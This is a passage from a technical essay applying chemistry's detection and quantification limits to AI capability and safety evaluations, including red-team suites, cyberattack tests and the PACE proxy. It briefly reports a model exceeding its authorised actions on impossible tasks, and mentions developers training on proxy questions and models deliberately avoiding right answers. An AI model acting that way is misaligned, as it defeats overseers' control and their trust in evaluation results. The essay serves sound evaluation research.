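The difference also affects how to read a negative result. In the 100-task test, the success rate that the evaluator would detect 80% of the time is about 19%. But a system that solves 15 tasks, just short of the pass mark, could still have a true rate of 22%, the 95% upper bound for that score. With β at 5%, the detection limit is the highest value this upper bound can take after a failure to detect, so it is safer to quote. *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of conversational agents' long-term memory, warns that a minimum detectable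 effect does not rule out all larger effects.

Two other recent papers calculate this figure to interpret their results. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how models diverge when they use the same stored memories, found an effect of 0.009 but could reliably detect only effects of 0.033 or more. It concluded that its 172 cases could not distinguish a small effect from none, and that it would need 10 to 15 times as many.

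*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that a change of wording raised one model's results by 27.6 points, below the minimum detectable effect of 34.9, and treats an effect of that size as neither shown nor ruled out. This comes close to the mistake EPA warns about. At that level of noise, the critical value for a single test would be about 24 points, so an estimate of 27.6 could count as a detection. The better reason for caution is that the study corrected for running many tests, which raises the critical value.

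### Zero successes

When a system without the capability cannot succeed at all, one success is enough to show that the capability is present. The critical count is 1. The detection limit is the success rate p at which a system fails all n tasks only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After zero successes, the same number is the 95% upper bound on the true success rate. It matches Currie's result for a detector with no background, whose detection limit is 3.00 counts.

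| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 20 tasks, the intervals given earlier reached 16% because they were two-sided.)

A score of zero puts an upper bound on a model's success rate only for tasks and conditions like those in the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any challenge in the hardest tier of its test on real software. The same result on more independent challenges would give a tighter bound. The zeros cannot show whether one model is closer to succeeding than the other.

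A small test with zero successes can still be good evidence of a change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time. Ten independent cases without a violation would show an improvement, since a model with a 48% rate would produce that result only about once in 700 tries. But the true rate could still be as high as 26%. To support a claim that violations are rarer than 1%, OpenAI would need about 300 such cases.

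The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks involve similarly small numbers. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts, and an earlier version completed it in three of ten. Two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time, so these results don't establish that the updated version is better at this attack. The updated version also completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Nobody completes a long attack by luck, so three successes are enough to show that the updated version can sometimes complete this one.

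The zero baseline needs checking. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a system with no capability has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 tasks. The critical count then rises from 1 to 4, and the detection limit rises from 3% to 7.6%. Evaluators who can inspect every apparent success by hand can avoid these increases.

### What counts as the baseline

In chemistry, a good blank goes through every step that a real sample does. An empty container in the detector is enough for substances that never contaminate laboratory supplies. But other substances, such as natural uranium, are found in the water, reagents and glassware, so EPA recommends processing a blank for them from start to finish. If that blank skips steps, it gives a baseline that is too low and varies too little.

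The simplest baseline for an AI test is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on four-option questions. This baseline is like the empty container because it leaves out other ways to succeed without the target capability, such as remembering a published answer or satisfying a lenient grader. In the 100-task test, if the true baseline is 15% instead of the assumed 10%, a system with none of the capability reaches the pass mark of 16 about 43% of the time.

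*Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025) adapts the blank to a neural network. The network detects the bright spots that radiation leaves in a phone camera's video, but sometimes produces false detections from other features of the image. The study therefore replaced the background count in Currie's formulas with the expected number of false detections. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), which tested whether language models reproduce memorised measurements of molecules digit by digit, reports its negative results as bounds above a floor. On a set of solubility data, the median result with no detected memorisation was still compatible with a retrieval rate of up to 17.6% on one measure, against a floor of 11.5%.

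A weaker model that goes through the same prompts, tools and grader is closer to a full blank, but its score is noisy too, which introduces the factor of √2. If the 10% baseline came from one weaker model's attempts at a separate set of 100 tasks, the detection limit would rise from 22% to about 28%. The comparison also shows only whether the new model is better than the weaker one, because any target capability the weaker model already has is subtracted out.

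For claims that AI helps novices do something dangerous, the natural baseline is how people perform without the AI, as in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Such baselines are expensive to measure and hard to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

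The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, which would have given the trial 90% power. At the observed baseline, it had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

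The trial's confidence interval is more informative than the lack of a significant difference. It runs from about a quarter of the unaided completion rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the result is compatible with substantial help as well as none. The baseline for growing cells missed the forecast in the other direction. Over half of the unaided participants succeeded, far more than expected, which left less room for an improvement to show. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline.

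### Comparing two models and bounding one

Developers often use red-team suites, sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, to claim that a new model is safer than the last. In July 2026, Kaur calculated how well eight such suites could support that claim. Kaur assumed that the old model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%, and simulated each comparison 8,000 times.

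| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest and SafetyBench are the extremes of the eight. Even the largest suite would miss a real halving about two times in five. The number of prompts that each model must answer for 80% power follows from the formula for comparing two proportions in a one-sided test at 5%:

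n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,679.

A two-sided test needs 4,670. This is difficult because the harm is rare. At a rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power to detect a halving.

Kaur argues that reporting only the power figures would understate what the same suites can do, because they can also bound a single model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 1%. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. With no harmful answers, the upper bound is 0.57% on AdvBench's 520 prompts and 0.14% on SafetyBench's 2,100. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains.

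Using 299 prompts limits only the chance of passing a model that is too harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail the test 78% of the time by giving at least one harmful answer. A developer who wants such a model to pass at least 80% of the time needs about 1,950 prompts and a rule that allows up to 12 harmful answers. This is far fewer than the 7,358 answers needed to compare two models, because the 1% limit is fixed and has no noise.

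These figures are best read as properties of a design, because Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, although many are variations on a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a suite provides about as much information as 0.29 times as many independent prompts.

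Trials are even harder to count when human red-teamers adapt to the model's answers. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each based on the previous reply, as a single trial. How strongly a failed campaign suggests that the model lacks a capability depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have it. Chemists run a similar check by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether their method detects it. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build comparable reference models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them.

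## Detection limits from a fitted calibration curve

The detection limit of 16 points for the invented test assumes that the evaluators know the calibration line exactly. But they fitted the line to eight reference systems, and a different eight would have given a slightly different line. *Decision and Detection Limits for Linear Calibration Curves* (Hubaux and Vos, 1970) shows how chemists can allow for this error. Its method raises the invented test's critical score from 16.6 to 19.3 and its detection limit from 16 to 22 points.

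### Reading both limits from a band

The method begins with an ordinary least-squares fit. This gives an intercept a, a slope b and a residual standard deviation s, which here are 10, 0.8 and 4. Hubaux and Vos then draw a band around the line to show where a new system's score should fall. At a capability of x, each edge of the band is this far from the line:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

A new system has a 5% chance of scoring above the upper edge and the same chance of scoring below the lower one. The multiplier t replaces the normal distribution's 1.645. It is larger, 1.943 for eight systems, because the evaluators estimated s from only a few systems.

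The 1 under the root represents the new system's scatter around the line. The term 1/n, where n is the number of reference systems, represents error in the height of the line. The last term represents error in the slope, where x̄ is the reference systems' average capability and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The slope error matters more the further x is from x̄, so the band is narrowest at x̄. For reference systems with capabilities of 0, 10, 20, ..., 70, x̄ is 35 and S is 4,200.

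The critical score is the height of the upper edge at zero capability:

critical score = a + t × s × √(1 + 1/n + x̄²/S)
= 10 + 1.943 × 4 × √(1 + 0.125 + 0.292) = 19.3.

The detection limit D is the capability at which the lower edge reaches the critical score. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

D = (t × s / b) × [√(1 + 1/n + x̄²/S) + √(1 + 1/n + (D − x̄)²/S)].

D appears on both sides, so the evaluators solve the equation by repeated substitution. Starting with 16.4 on the right gives 22.2, substituting 22.2 gives 22.05, and further rounds barely change the result. As a check, a system with a capability of 22.05 should score 27.6 on average, and the lower edge of its range of scores is 8.4 points below that, at the critical score.

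About half of the increase from 16.4 to 22 comes from having to estimate s, and the other half from error in the line. The new system's score of 42 is far above 19.3, so the system has at least some of the target capability. Whether its capability is above 30 depends on the interval around that one score. The detection limit is still useful because it is below the threshold, so the test would rarely miss a system with a capability of 30.

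If the slope b is too uncertain, meaning smaller than t times its standard error, the lower edge never reaches the critical score and the test has no detection limit. The invented test does have one, since the standard error of its slope is 4/√4,200, or 0.06.

*Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) suggests using the lower edge at zero capability as a "rejection threshold". A reading below it is too far under the baseline to be a chance fluctuation, so the analyst should look for an error. In the invented test, the threshold would be a score of 0.7. On a four-option test with a baseline of 25%, a score far below chance could mean that the grader is broken or that the model is avoiding the right answers.

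Chemists don't always use the whole method. Mocak, Bond and colleagues (1997), in *A Statistical Overview of Standard (IUPAC and ACS) and New Procedures*, also take the height of the band's upper edge at zero, but convert it directly into a concentration and call that the limit of detection. For the invented test, this would give 11.6 points, which is again a critical level, not a detection limit. But their reason for using the band is sound. When they measured cadmium with five electrochemical techniques, a common calculation that ignores error in the line gave a negative detection limit for one of the techniques.

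### Whether AI systems meet the assumptions

Hubaux and Vos assume that the standards are independent, that readings scatter equally at every level, that the chemist knows the standards' contents exactly, and that errors are normally distributed. A chemist can come close to meeting all four assumptions with careful preparation, but AI evaluators have to use whatever reference systems already exist.

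Reference systems often share training data and methods, and they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture, are similar in size, or are more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation would arise even between unrelated forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

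Mistakes that every system shares do little harm, because they lower the new system's score along with the line. Deviations shared by only some of the reference systems are a bigger problem. Suppose one developer made the four weakest systems in the invented test and another made the four strongest, and that deviations within each group correlate at 0.5. The line absorbs much of each shared deviation, so s is too small. A third developer's system with none of the capability would exceed the critical score about one time in eight, instead of one in twenty. If the two developers' systems alternated along the range, it would do so about one time in twelve. Evaluators should therefore avoid a reference set in which one developer supplies all the weak systems.

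The assumption of constant scatter is also doubtful, because chance makes scores on a pass-or-fail test vary most when the success rate is near 50%. One of the statistical models compared in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) makes the variance of a score proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score. If the invented test followed this rule, the scatter at the baseline would be about 2.7 points, and using the 4 points from the fit would make the limits too high. Chemists have the same problem when readings vary more at high concentrations. *Estimating Detection Limits in Chromatography from Calibration Data* (2018) found that ordinary least squares could give detection limits up to ten times those from other methods, including a weighted fit. In AI tests, the limits could instead be too low, for example if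 weak systems fail erratically because they misread the instructions.

The assumption of known contents is the hardest to meet, because a reference system's target capability is itself an estimate from a slower test or a human study. An error in that estimate shifts the system sideways on the graph, which looks like an error in the score. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points, the apparent score error has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. That would double the residual variance, raising s from 4 to 5.7 and the calculated detection limit to about 31, just above the threshold of 30. The fitted slope would also be about 4% too flat.

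Part of this increase is artificial, because errors in the reference systems' capabilities do not add noise to the new system's score. *Limits of detection in linear regression with errors in the concentration* (Riu, del Río Bocio and colleagues, 2003) presents a method for chemists that accounts for errors on both axes. AI evaluators could use the same approach, but they would need to know the size of the error in each reference capability, and few human studies are big enough to measure that well.

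With only eight systems, evaluators can't check whether errors follow a bell curve. The most likely problem is a single system far from the line for a reason unrelated to its capability. For example, if the reference system with zero capability has memorised some answers and scores 12 points too high, it alone raises the fitted baseline by 5 points, because it strongly influences that end of the line. The bell curve also fits poorly when the baseline is close to zero, where exact calculations with counts are safer.

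### Choosing the reference systems

More reference systems lower the detection limit in two ways: they reduce the error in the line, and they give a better estimate of s, so t gets smaller. Mocak and colleagues calculated the root at zero for evenly spaced standards that start at zero. It falls from 1.304 with four standards to 1.160 with ten and 1.062 with thirty. The change in t matters more when there are very few systems. These are the results for the invented test if the systems are evenly spaced from 0 to 70 and s stays at 4:

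| Reference systems | t | Critical score | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.92 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 21.9 | 27.9 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 1.81 | 18.3 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

With four systems, the test could not reliably detect a capability at the threshold of 30. Adding a fifth would bring the detection limit below the threshold. Going from 20 to 30 systems would lower the limit by less than a point.

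The range of the reference systems matters mainly at the weak end. Hubaux and Vos studied the range ratio, roughly the highest content divided by the lowest, and found that widening it beyond about 20 helps very little. With eight evenly spaced systems, the invented test's critical score would be 25.1 at a ratio of 2, 20.4 at a ratio of 5 and 19.5 at a ratio of 20, and no ratio could bring it below 19.3. Once the weakest reference system has almost none of the capability, the evaluators know the baseline about as well as eight systems allow. Restricting the eight systems to the range from 0 to 35 would leave the detection limit at 22.

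Leaving out weak systems does more harm. If the eight systems had capabilities from 30 to 100, the critical score would be 21.4 and the detection limit 26. Even these figures assume the line stays straight below 30, where the evaluators have no data. Evaluators can often fill this gap with older models, but an old model may be weak in a different way from a new model that lacks only the target capability.

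Placement within the range makes less difference. Four systems at 0 and four at 70 would give a detection limit of 21.3, slightly better than even spacing. The improvement is hardly worth having, because without systems in the middle an evaluator could not tell whether the relationship was curved. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used optimal design theory to choose the subset of language models whose fit would have the smallest expected prediction error across all the available models. Twelve models were enough to reproduce the main trends, and the chosen ones covered a wide range of capabilities. An evaluator who cares most about the baseline would want to minimise the error at zero capability instead.

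For m repeated measurements of the unknown sample, Hubaux and Vos replace the 1 under the root with 1/m, because averaging reduces the sample's scatter. This substitution would be wrong for the invented test, where most of the scatter comes from lasting differences between systems, which repeated runs do not average out. Using 1/5 for five runs would give a critical score of 16.1 instead of the correct value of about 19.0.

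The new system must also resemble the reference systems. Bowyer and colleagues used 30 reference models to predict other models' full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions. Their best method had a typical error of 1.9 points when the reference and test models came from the same mix. The error rose to 11.4 points when they chose the reference models from the weaker half and tested on the strongest 30%. In that test, a plain average over randomly chosen questions had an error of 3.8 points. Testing on a family of models absent from the reference set barely changed the best method's error.

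This is encouraging for predicting the scores of models from new developers, but worrying for new frontier models, which are often stronger than every reference system. The prediction band widens beyond the strongest reference system, but only to allow for error in the fitted straight line, not for the possibility that the relationship bends. The experiment was also a fairly easy calibration, because the questions came from the benchmark whose score the researchers wanted to predict. A proxy for a dangerous capability is usually much less like its target.

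### When the calibration is curved

A test's calibration curve is often flat at the bottom. If weak systems can't do even the easiest tasks, an increase in capability hardly changes their scores. A straight line fitted to the whole range would then give a detection limit that is too low.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers several such cases in its ISO 11843 standards. *Capability of Detection* (ISO, 2000), the second part, deals with straight calibration lines where the scatter is constant or changes linearly with the content. The fifth part (ISO, 2008) extends the method to curves, using a precision profile, which describes how the standard deviation of a measurement changes with the quantity measured. ISO intends this part for tests such as immunoassays for dioxins and hormone-like chemicals in the environment.

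For an AI test, evaluators would first describe the scatter of scores at each level of capability and divide it by the slope of the calibration curve to express it in units of capability. They would then calculate the critical value and the detection limit directly in those units.

Suppose the invented test really follows the curve

score = 10 + 0.4 × capability + 0.006 × capability².

The curve reaches a score of 67 at a capability of 70, almost the same as the straight line's 66, but it rises only half as steeply at zero. With a constant scatter of 4 points of score, the curve's precision profile is 4/0.4 = 10 points of capability at zero, 6.3 at a capability of 20, and 3.2 at 70. For the straight line, it is 5 everywhere.

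The critical value is 1.645 × 10 = 16.4 points of capability. The scatter at the detection limit is about 5.7 points, so the detection limit is 1.645 × 5.7 = 9.4 points higher, or about 26. The straight line gave a detection limit of 16, also assuming that the evaluators know the relation exactly. An evaluator who overlooked the curvature would understate the detection limit by about 10 points, and error in the fitted curve would raise the limit further.

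ISO requires the calibration function to be continuous, differentiable, and either always rising or always falling. An AI test can break the last condition if more capable models also refuse more often, because the same score could then come from a weak model or from a strong one that declined to answer. Reference systems are also harder to choose when the function is curved. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), a paper on predicting how models improve with size and data, explains that the best placement of measurement points on a curve typically depends on the parameters the experimenter is trying to estimate. The fit can also depend heavily on which family of curves the experimenter assumes.

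Evaluators may not need to know the exact detection limit. ISO's *capability of detection methodology for comparing the minimum detectable value*, the fourth part of the series, tests only whether the limit is below a given level. It drops the assumptions about straight lines and scatter, which ISO says are often doubtful near zero. AI evaluators could adapt the method by comparing several systems that lack the capability with several whose capability is at the threshold. This would test whether the evaluation can detect the capability at the threshold, which is what matters for a safety decision, but evaluators would still have to find systems at that level.

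### PACE and its 14 reference models

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a calibrated proxy for AI agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars and take days to run on one model. The proxy predicts a model's benchmark result from 100 short questions, at less than 1% of the cost. The four target benchmarks are GAIA, which tests general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench, which test software work.

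The questions come from a pool of 19 ordinary benchmarks. PACE picks one set on which models rank in nearly the same order as on the target, and another that also captures much of the overall pattern of differences between models. It predicts the target score with a separate regression on each set and takes a weighted average of the two predictions. To avoid treating the reference scores as exact, PACE repeatedly redrew the target's tasks at random and fitted the regressions to all the resulting scores. This reduced the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 points.

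To measure these errors, the researchers left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the regressions using the other 13, and then predicted the left-out model's score.

| Target | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
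| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

The proxy's average error is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where it also ranks the models least accurately, probably because the 14 models' scores are close together. When reference systems cover a narrow range, even a poor proxy can have a small average error. On GAIA, the average error is 5.77 points, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about one prediction in ten is off by more than 12 points. Song and colleagues give no error bars, and an average over 14 errors is uncertain by about a fifth.

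Leaving models out is essential with so few of them. The Hubaux and Vos formula takes s from the scatter around a line with only two fitted numbers, but a regression on 100 questions can pass almost exactly through 13 models. For comparison, the researchers tried the lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits their weights in one step. Its average error was 0.51 points on models it had already seen and 5.69 on models left out. A detection limit calculated from the first figure would be far too low. PACE's average error fell only from 4.02 points with 25 questions to 3.44 with 500.

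Song and colleagues acknowledge that 14 models are few for 100 questions, and that the weights on individual questions may be unreliable. They expect larger errors for models with new architectures or training methods, and recommend refreshing the reference set periodically. A developer who knew the questions could train on them and raise the predicted score without improving the agent. All four targets used the same agent software, so the method may work less well with other tools. PACE cannot predict the part of an agent's performance that depends on abilities missing from the 19 source benchmarks.

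The choice of questions is another reason for caution. Of the 100 questions used to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests code repair from text descriptions, 63 are visual puzzles or questions about web pages. The researchers explain that most of the 14 models already do well on direct coding questions, so those questions no longer separate them. Visual puzzles may track coding skill among these models only because their developers improved both together. That link might not hold for a new model trained mainly on code, and its developer would not notice without running the full benchmark.

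PACE is designed to compare strong models, and its reference set includes GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All 14 models in the set have the target capabilities, so their scores don't directly measure a baseline. To calculate a detection limit for PACE, evaluators would have to add much weaker models and check that the same 100 questions still predicted their scores.

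## The quantification limit at a chosen precision

The quantification limit is the smallest true capability that evaluators can estimate with a stated relative precision. It is usually much higher than the detection limit, at which a test will usually detect a system but gives only a rough idea of how capable it is. In Currie's simplest case, the detection limit is 3.29σ and readings have a standard deviation of σ, so the relative standard deviation there is about 30%. American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory* gives the same figure. At that limit, about one estimate in ten would miss the true value by more than half of that value.

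### Where the factor of ten comes from

Suppose readings scatter around the true value with the same standard deviation σ at every level. At a true amount L, the relative standard deviation is σ/L. Currie sets this to 10% by default, which gives a quantification limit of 10σ, or 3.04 times the detection limit. For a precision of 1/k the limit is kσ, so an analyst who accepts 20% has a limit of 5σ. If the analyst subtracts a single paired blank reading, the 10% limit rises by a factor of √2 to 14.1σ.

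The gap between the detection limit and the quantification limit is much wider for counts. With no background, a count of N has a standard deviation of √N and a relative standard deviation of 1/√N. As NIST points out, a relative standard deviation of 10% then requires 100 counts, while the detection limit is 3.

The same thing happens in an AI test on which a system without the target capability always fails. If a system has a true success rate of p on n independent tasks, the relative standard error of its score is √((1 − p)/(np)). Setting this equal to a chosen precision r and solving for p gives

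quantification limit = 1/(1 + n × r²).

| Tasks | Detection limit | 20% quantification limit | 10% quantification limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 56% | 83% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

A test with 100 tasks will almost always detect a 3% success rate, but the relative standard error of the measured rate is 10% or less only if the true rate is at least 50%. The updated Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on an industrial control system. This was enough for a detection, but the estimated success rate of 30% has a relative standard error of 48%.

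### Choosing the precision

Mocak and colleagues object that the factor of ten has no statistical significance, and propose nine instead. They use 3σ as the threshold for deciding that a substance is present and 6σ as the level at which detection is nearly certain. A sample at 9σ then has the same 0.135% chance of reading below 6σ as a blank has of reading above 3σ. With 5% error rates, the same method would give about 4.9σ, which is close to the 20% limit.

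Their rule guarantees that a quantifiable sample will look clearly different from a blank, but people who use a measurement usually want to know how far off it might be. Currie's factor limits this directly because it is the reciprocal of the error they will accept, though the choice of 10% for that error is still a convention.

Other fields have chosen different precisions. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), an international guideline for measuring drugs in blood and other samples, allows a relative standard deviation of 20% at the lower quantification limit for chromatography and 15% at higher levels. For tests that rely on a molecule binding to the drug, it allows 25% at the lower limit and 20% at higher levels. *Evaluation of electrochemiluminescence immunoassays for immunosuppressive drugs on the Roche cobas e411* allows at most 10% on control samples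 but uses 20% for the quantification limit of the same instrument. *The Roche Total Mycophenolic Acid® assay* also uses 20%, but calls that level the "functional sensitivity".

In AI evaluations, the precision needed depends on the claim. An evaluator who wants to claim that a new model is 10% more capable than the last one needs a relative error well below 10% on both models' scores. Someone who only wants to know whether a system is below a threshold of 30 can accept a relative error of 100% on an estimate of 5, because an error of 5 points would not change the answer.

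### Solving for the limit on a calibration line

With a calibration curve, evaluators need the standard error of the capability, not of the score. On a straight line, they divide the score's standard error by the slope. In the notation used for Hubaux and Vos's band, this gives

standard error at capability x = (s/b) × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

The quantification limit is the x at which this equals r × x. For the invented test, s/b is 4/0.8 = 5 points of capability. At 10% precision, squaring both sides gives

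x² = 2,500 × (1.125 + (x − 35)²/4,200),

whose positive solution is 55.3. At 20% precision, the 2,500 becomes 625 and the solution is 26.7. The invented test therefore has quantification limits of about 55 and 27 points. If the evaluators knew the line exactly, the limits would be 50 and 25.

Calculating the standard error at several capabilities confirms both figures:

| True capability | Standard error | Relative standard error |
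|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 22 (detection limit) | 5.4 | 25% |
| 27 | 5.3 | 20% |
| 30 (threshold) | 5.3 | 18% |
| 40 | 5.3 | 13% |
| 55 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 70 | 6.0 | 8.5% |

The new system's score of 42 corresponds to a capability of 40, which is between the 20% and 10% limits. To measure a system at the threshold of 30 with 10% precision, the evaluators would have to reduce the scatter of scores around the line from 4 points to about 2.3.

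Some precisions cannot be achieved at any level. Currie warns that a quantification limit exists only if the slope is known well enough, because an error in the slope shifts every estimate by a similar proportion. The slope of the invented line has a relative standard error of 7.7%. Even if the line continued indefinitely, the relative error of an estimate would never fall below about 7%, so the test has no quantification limit at 5% precision.

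The limits are also uncertain, because the evaluators estimated the scatter from only eight systems. By Currie's rule of thumb, that estimate has a relative uncertainty of about 29%. The 10% limit would be about 84 if the true scatter were 29% higher than the estimated 4 points, and about 38 if it were 29% lower.

Evaluators should also define "relative error". *Estimate a limit of quantification (LOQ)*, the manual page for the calibration program chemCal, uses half the width of a 95% confidence interval instead of the standard error, with a default maximum relative error of one-third. For the invented test, this gives a limit of 39 points. With eight reference systems, half the interval is 2.45 standard errors, so chemCal's 33% is equivalent to a relative standard error of 14%, which is stricter than a 20% limit based on the standard error.

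### Detected but not measured

Suppose another system scores 30. This is well above the critical score of 19.3, so the evaluators have detected the target capability. The estimate is 25 points, with a standard error of 5.4, or 21%. They should report all of this and add that the estimate does not meet the 20% standard. As with the detection limit, they should not replace the estimate with "below 27".

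The result supports the claim that the system has some of the target capability, but it is weak evidence about progress. If the developer's previous system had an estimated capability of 20, the increase of 5 points would have a standard error of about 7, which is too large to support a headline that capability had risen by a quarter.

*Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) includes detection and quantification limits among 60 metrics for checking the medical data that developers use to train and test AI models. These limits describe the instruments that produced the data, not the models' abilities.

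### What repeated runs can reduce

If all of the invented test's residual scatter came from run-to-run noise, averaging five runs of the new system would reduce the 1 under the root to 0.2, and the equation for 10% precision would be

x² = 2,500 × (0.2 + 0.125 + (x − 35)²/4,200).

The limit would drop from 55 to 29 points, just below the threshold. An evaluator could get this figure by changing a single setting in chemCal, the number of replicate measurements.

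It would be wrong, because most of the scatter comes from lasting differences between systems. Five runs reduce the new system's variance only from 16 to 14.8, and the 10% limit from 55 to 53. Unlimited runs would reduce the limit only to about 52.5. Currie recommends caution for the same reason, because replication reduces random error but not any unsuspected systematic error.

Chemists have a close equivalent to the differences between AI systems. The same amount of a drug can give different readings in plasma from different people, because other substances in the plasma interfere. Measuring one person's sample many times would not reveal this variation. ICH therefore has laboratories add known amounts of the drug to plasma from at least six sources and check each one separately. The AI counterpart would be to separately test several reference systems that have the same target capability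 but come from different developers.

Differences between laboratories also limit precision. According to the trade magazine LCGC Europe, the results of about 10,000 studies show that the relative spread between laboratories is about 2% for a pure substance and doubles with each hundredfold fall in concentration. At one part per million it is 16%, so a laboratory with very consistent readings could still disagree with others by more than its own repeats suggest.

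To reduce the lasting scatter, evaluators need several different proxies. Suppose they averaged four proxies, each with the same calibration line and a residual scatter of 4 points, and a system's lasting deviations on them were uncorrelated. The scatter of the average would be 2 points and the 10% limit about 27. If the deviations correlated at 0.5, as they might when all four proxies draw on the same training data, the limit would be about 42, which is still a much bigger improvement than any number of repeat runs could bring. Adding reference systems would also help, but on its own it could not bring the limit below 50, because it removes only the error in the calibration line.

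### When the spread changes with the level

The 10σ rule assumes the same scatter at every capability level. When scatter varies, evaluators can use a precision profile, as ISO does for detection limits. The relative error at each level is the profile's standard deviation there, in units of capability, divided by the capability. The quantification limit is the lowest level at which the relative error falls to the chosen precision.

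*Urinary Iodine Quantification in Epidemiological Studies* measured such a profile for two versions of a laboratory method. These are the relative standard deviations at three of the concentrations it tested:

| Iodine (micrograms per litre) | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| 115 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 516 | 2.4% | 3.1% |

At 13 micrograms, the second version meets a 10% standard and the first only a 20% one. At 516 micrograms, the first version is slightly better, so a single figure for each method's precision would be misleading. The first version's absolute scatter also rises from 2.5 micrograms at the lowest concentration to 12.4 at the highest.

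David Rocke and Stefan Lorenzato proposed a two-component model for this pattern in 1995. One error has a constant size and dominates near zero. The other is proportional to the amount and dominates at high levels. If the calibration line has intercept a and slope b, the model is

reading = a + b × x × e^η + ε,

where ε is the constant error and η the proportional one. When η is small, the variance of an estimate at level x is approximately σ₀² + (ρx)². Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of ε divided by b, and ρ is the standard deviation of η. Dividing by x² gives the squared relative error, σ₀²/x² + ρ². Setting this equal to r² and solving gives

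quantification limit = σ₀/√(r² − ρ²).

With no proportional error, the quantification limit at 10% precision is Currie's 10σ₀. With a proportional error of 6%, it rises to 12.5σ₀, and with 10%, no such limit exists because estimates never become precise enough. If the invented test had a proportional error of 6% on top of its constant 5 points, its limit would rise from 50 to about 63, even with a perfectly known line.

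In a similar case, Currie adds the standard deviations instead of the variances, so the scatter is σ₀ + 0.04x. The detection limit rises only from 3.29σ₀ to 3.52σ₀, while the quantification limit rises from 10σ₀ to 16.7σ₀. An evaluator who estimated the scatter only from weak systems would therefore get the detection limit nearly right but greatly underestimate the quantification limit. In a later paper, Currie lists the way scatter changes with concentration among the problems that remained after international agreement on definitions.

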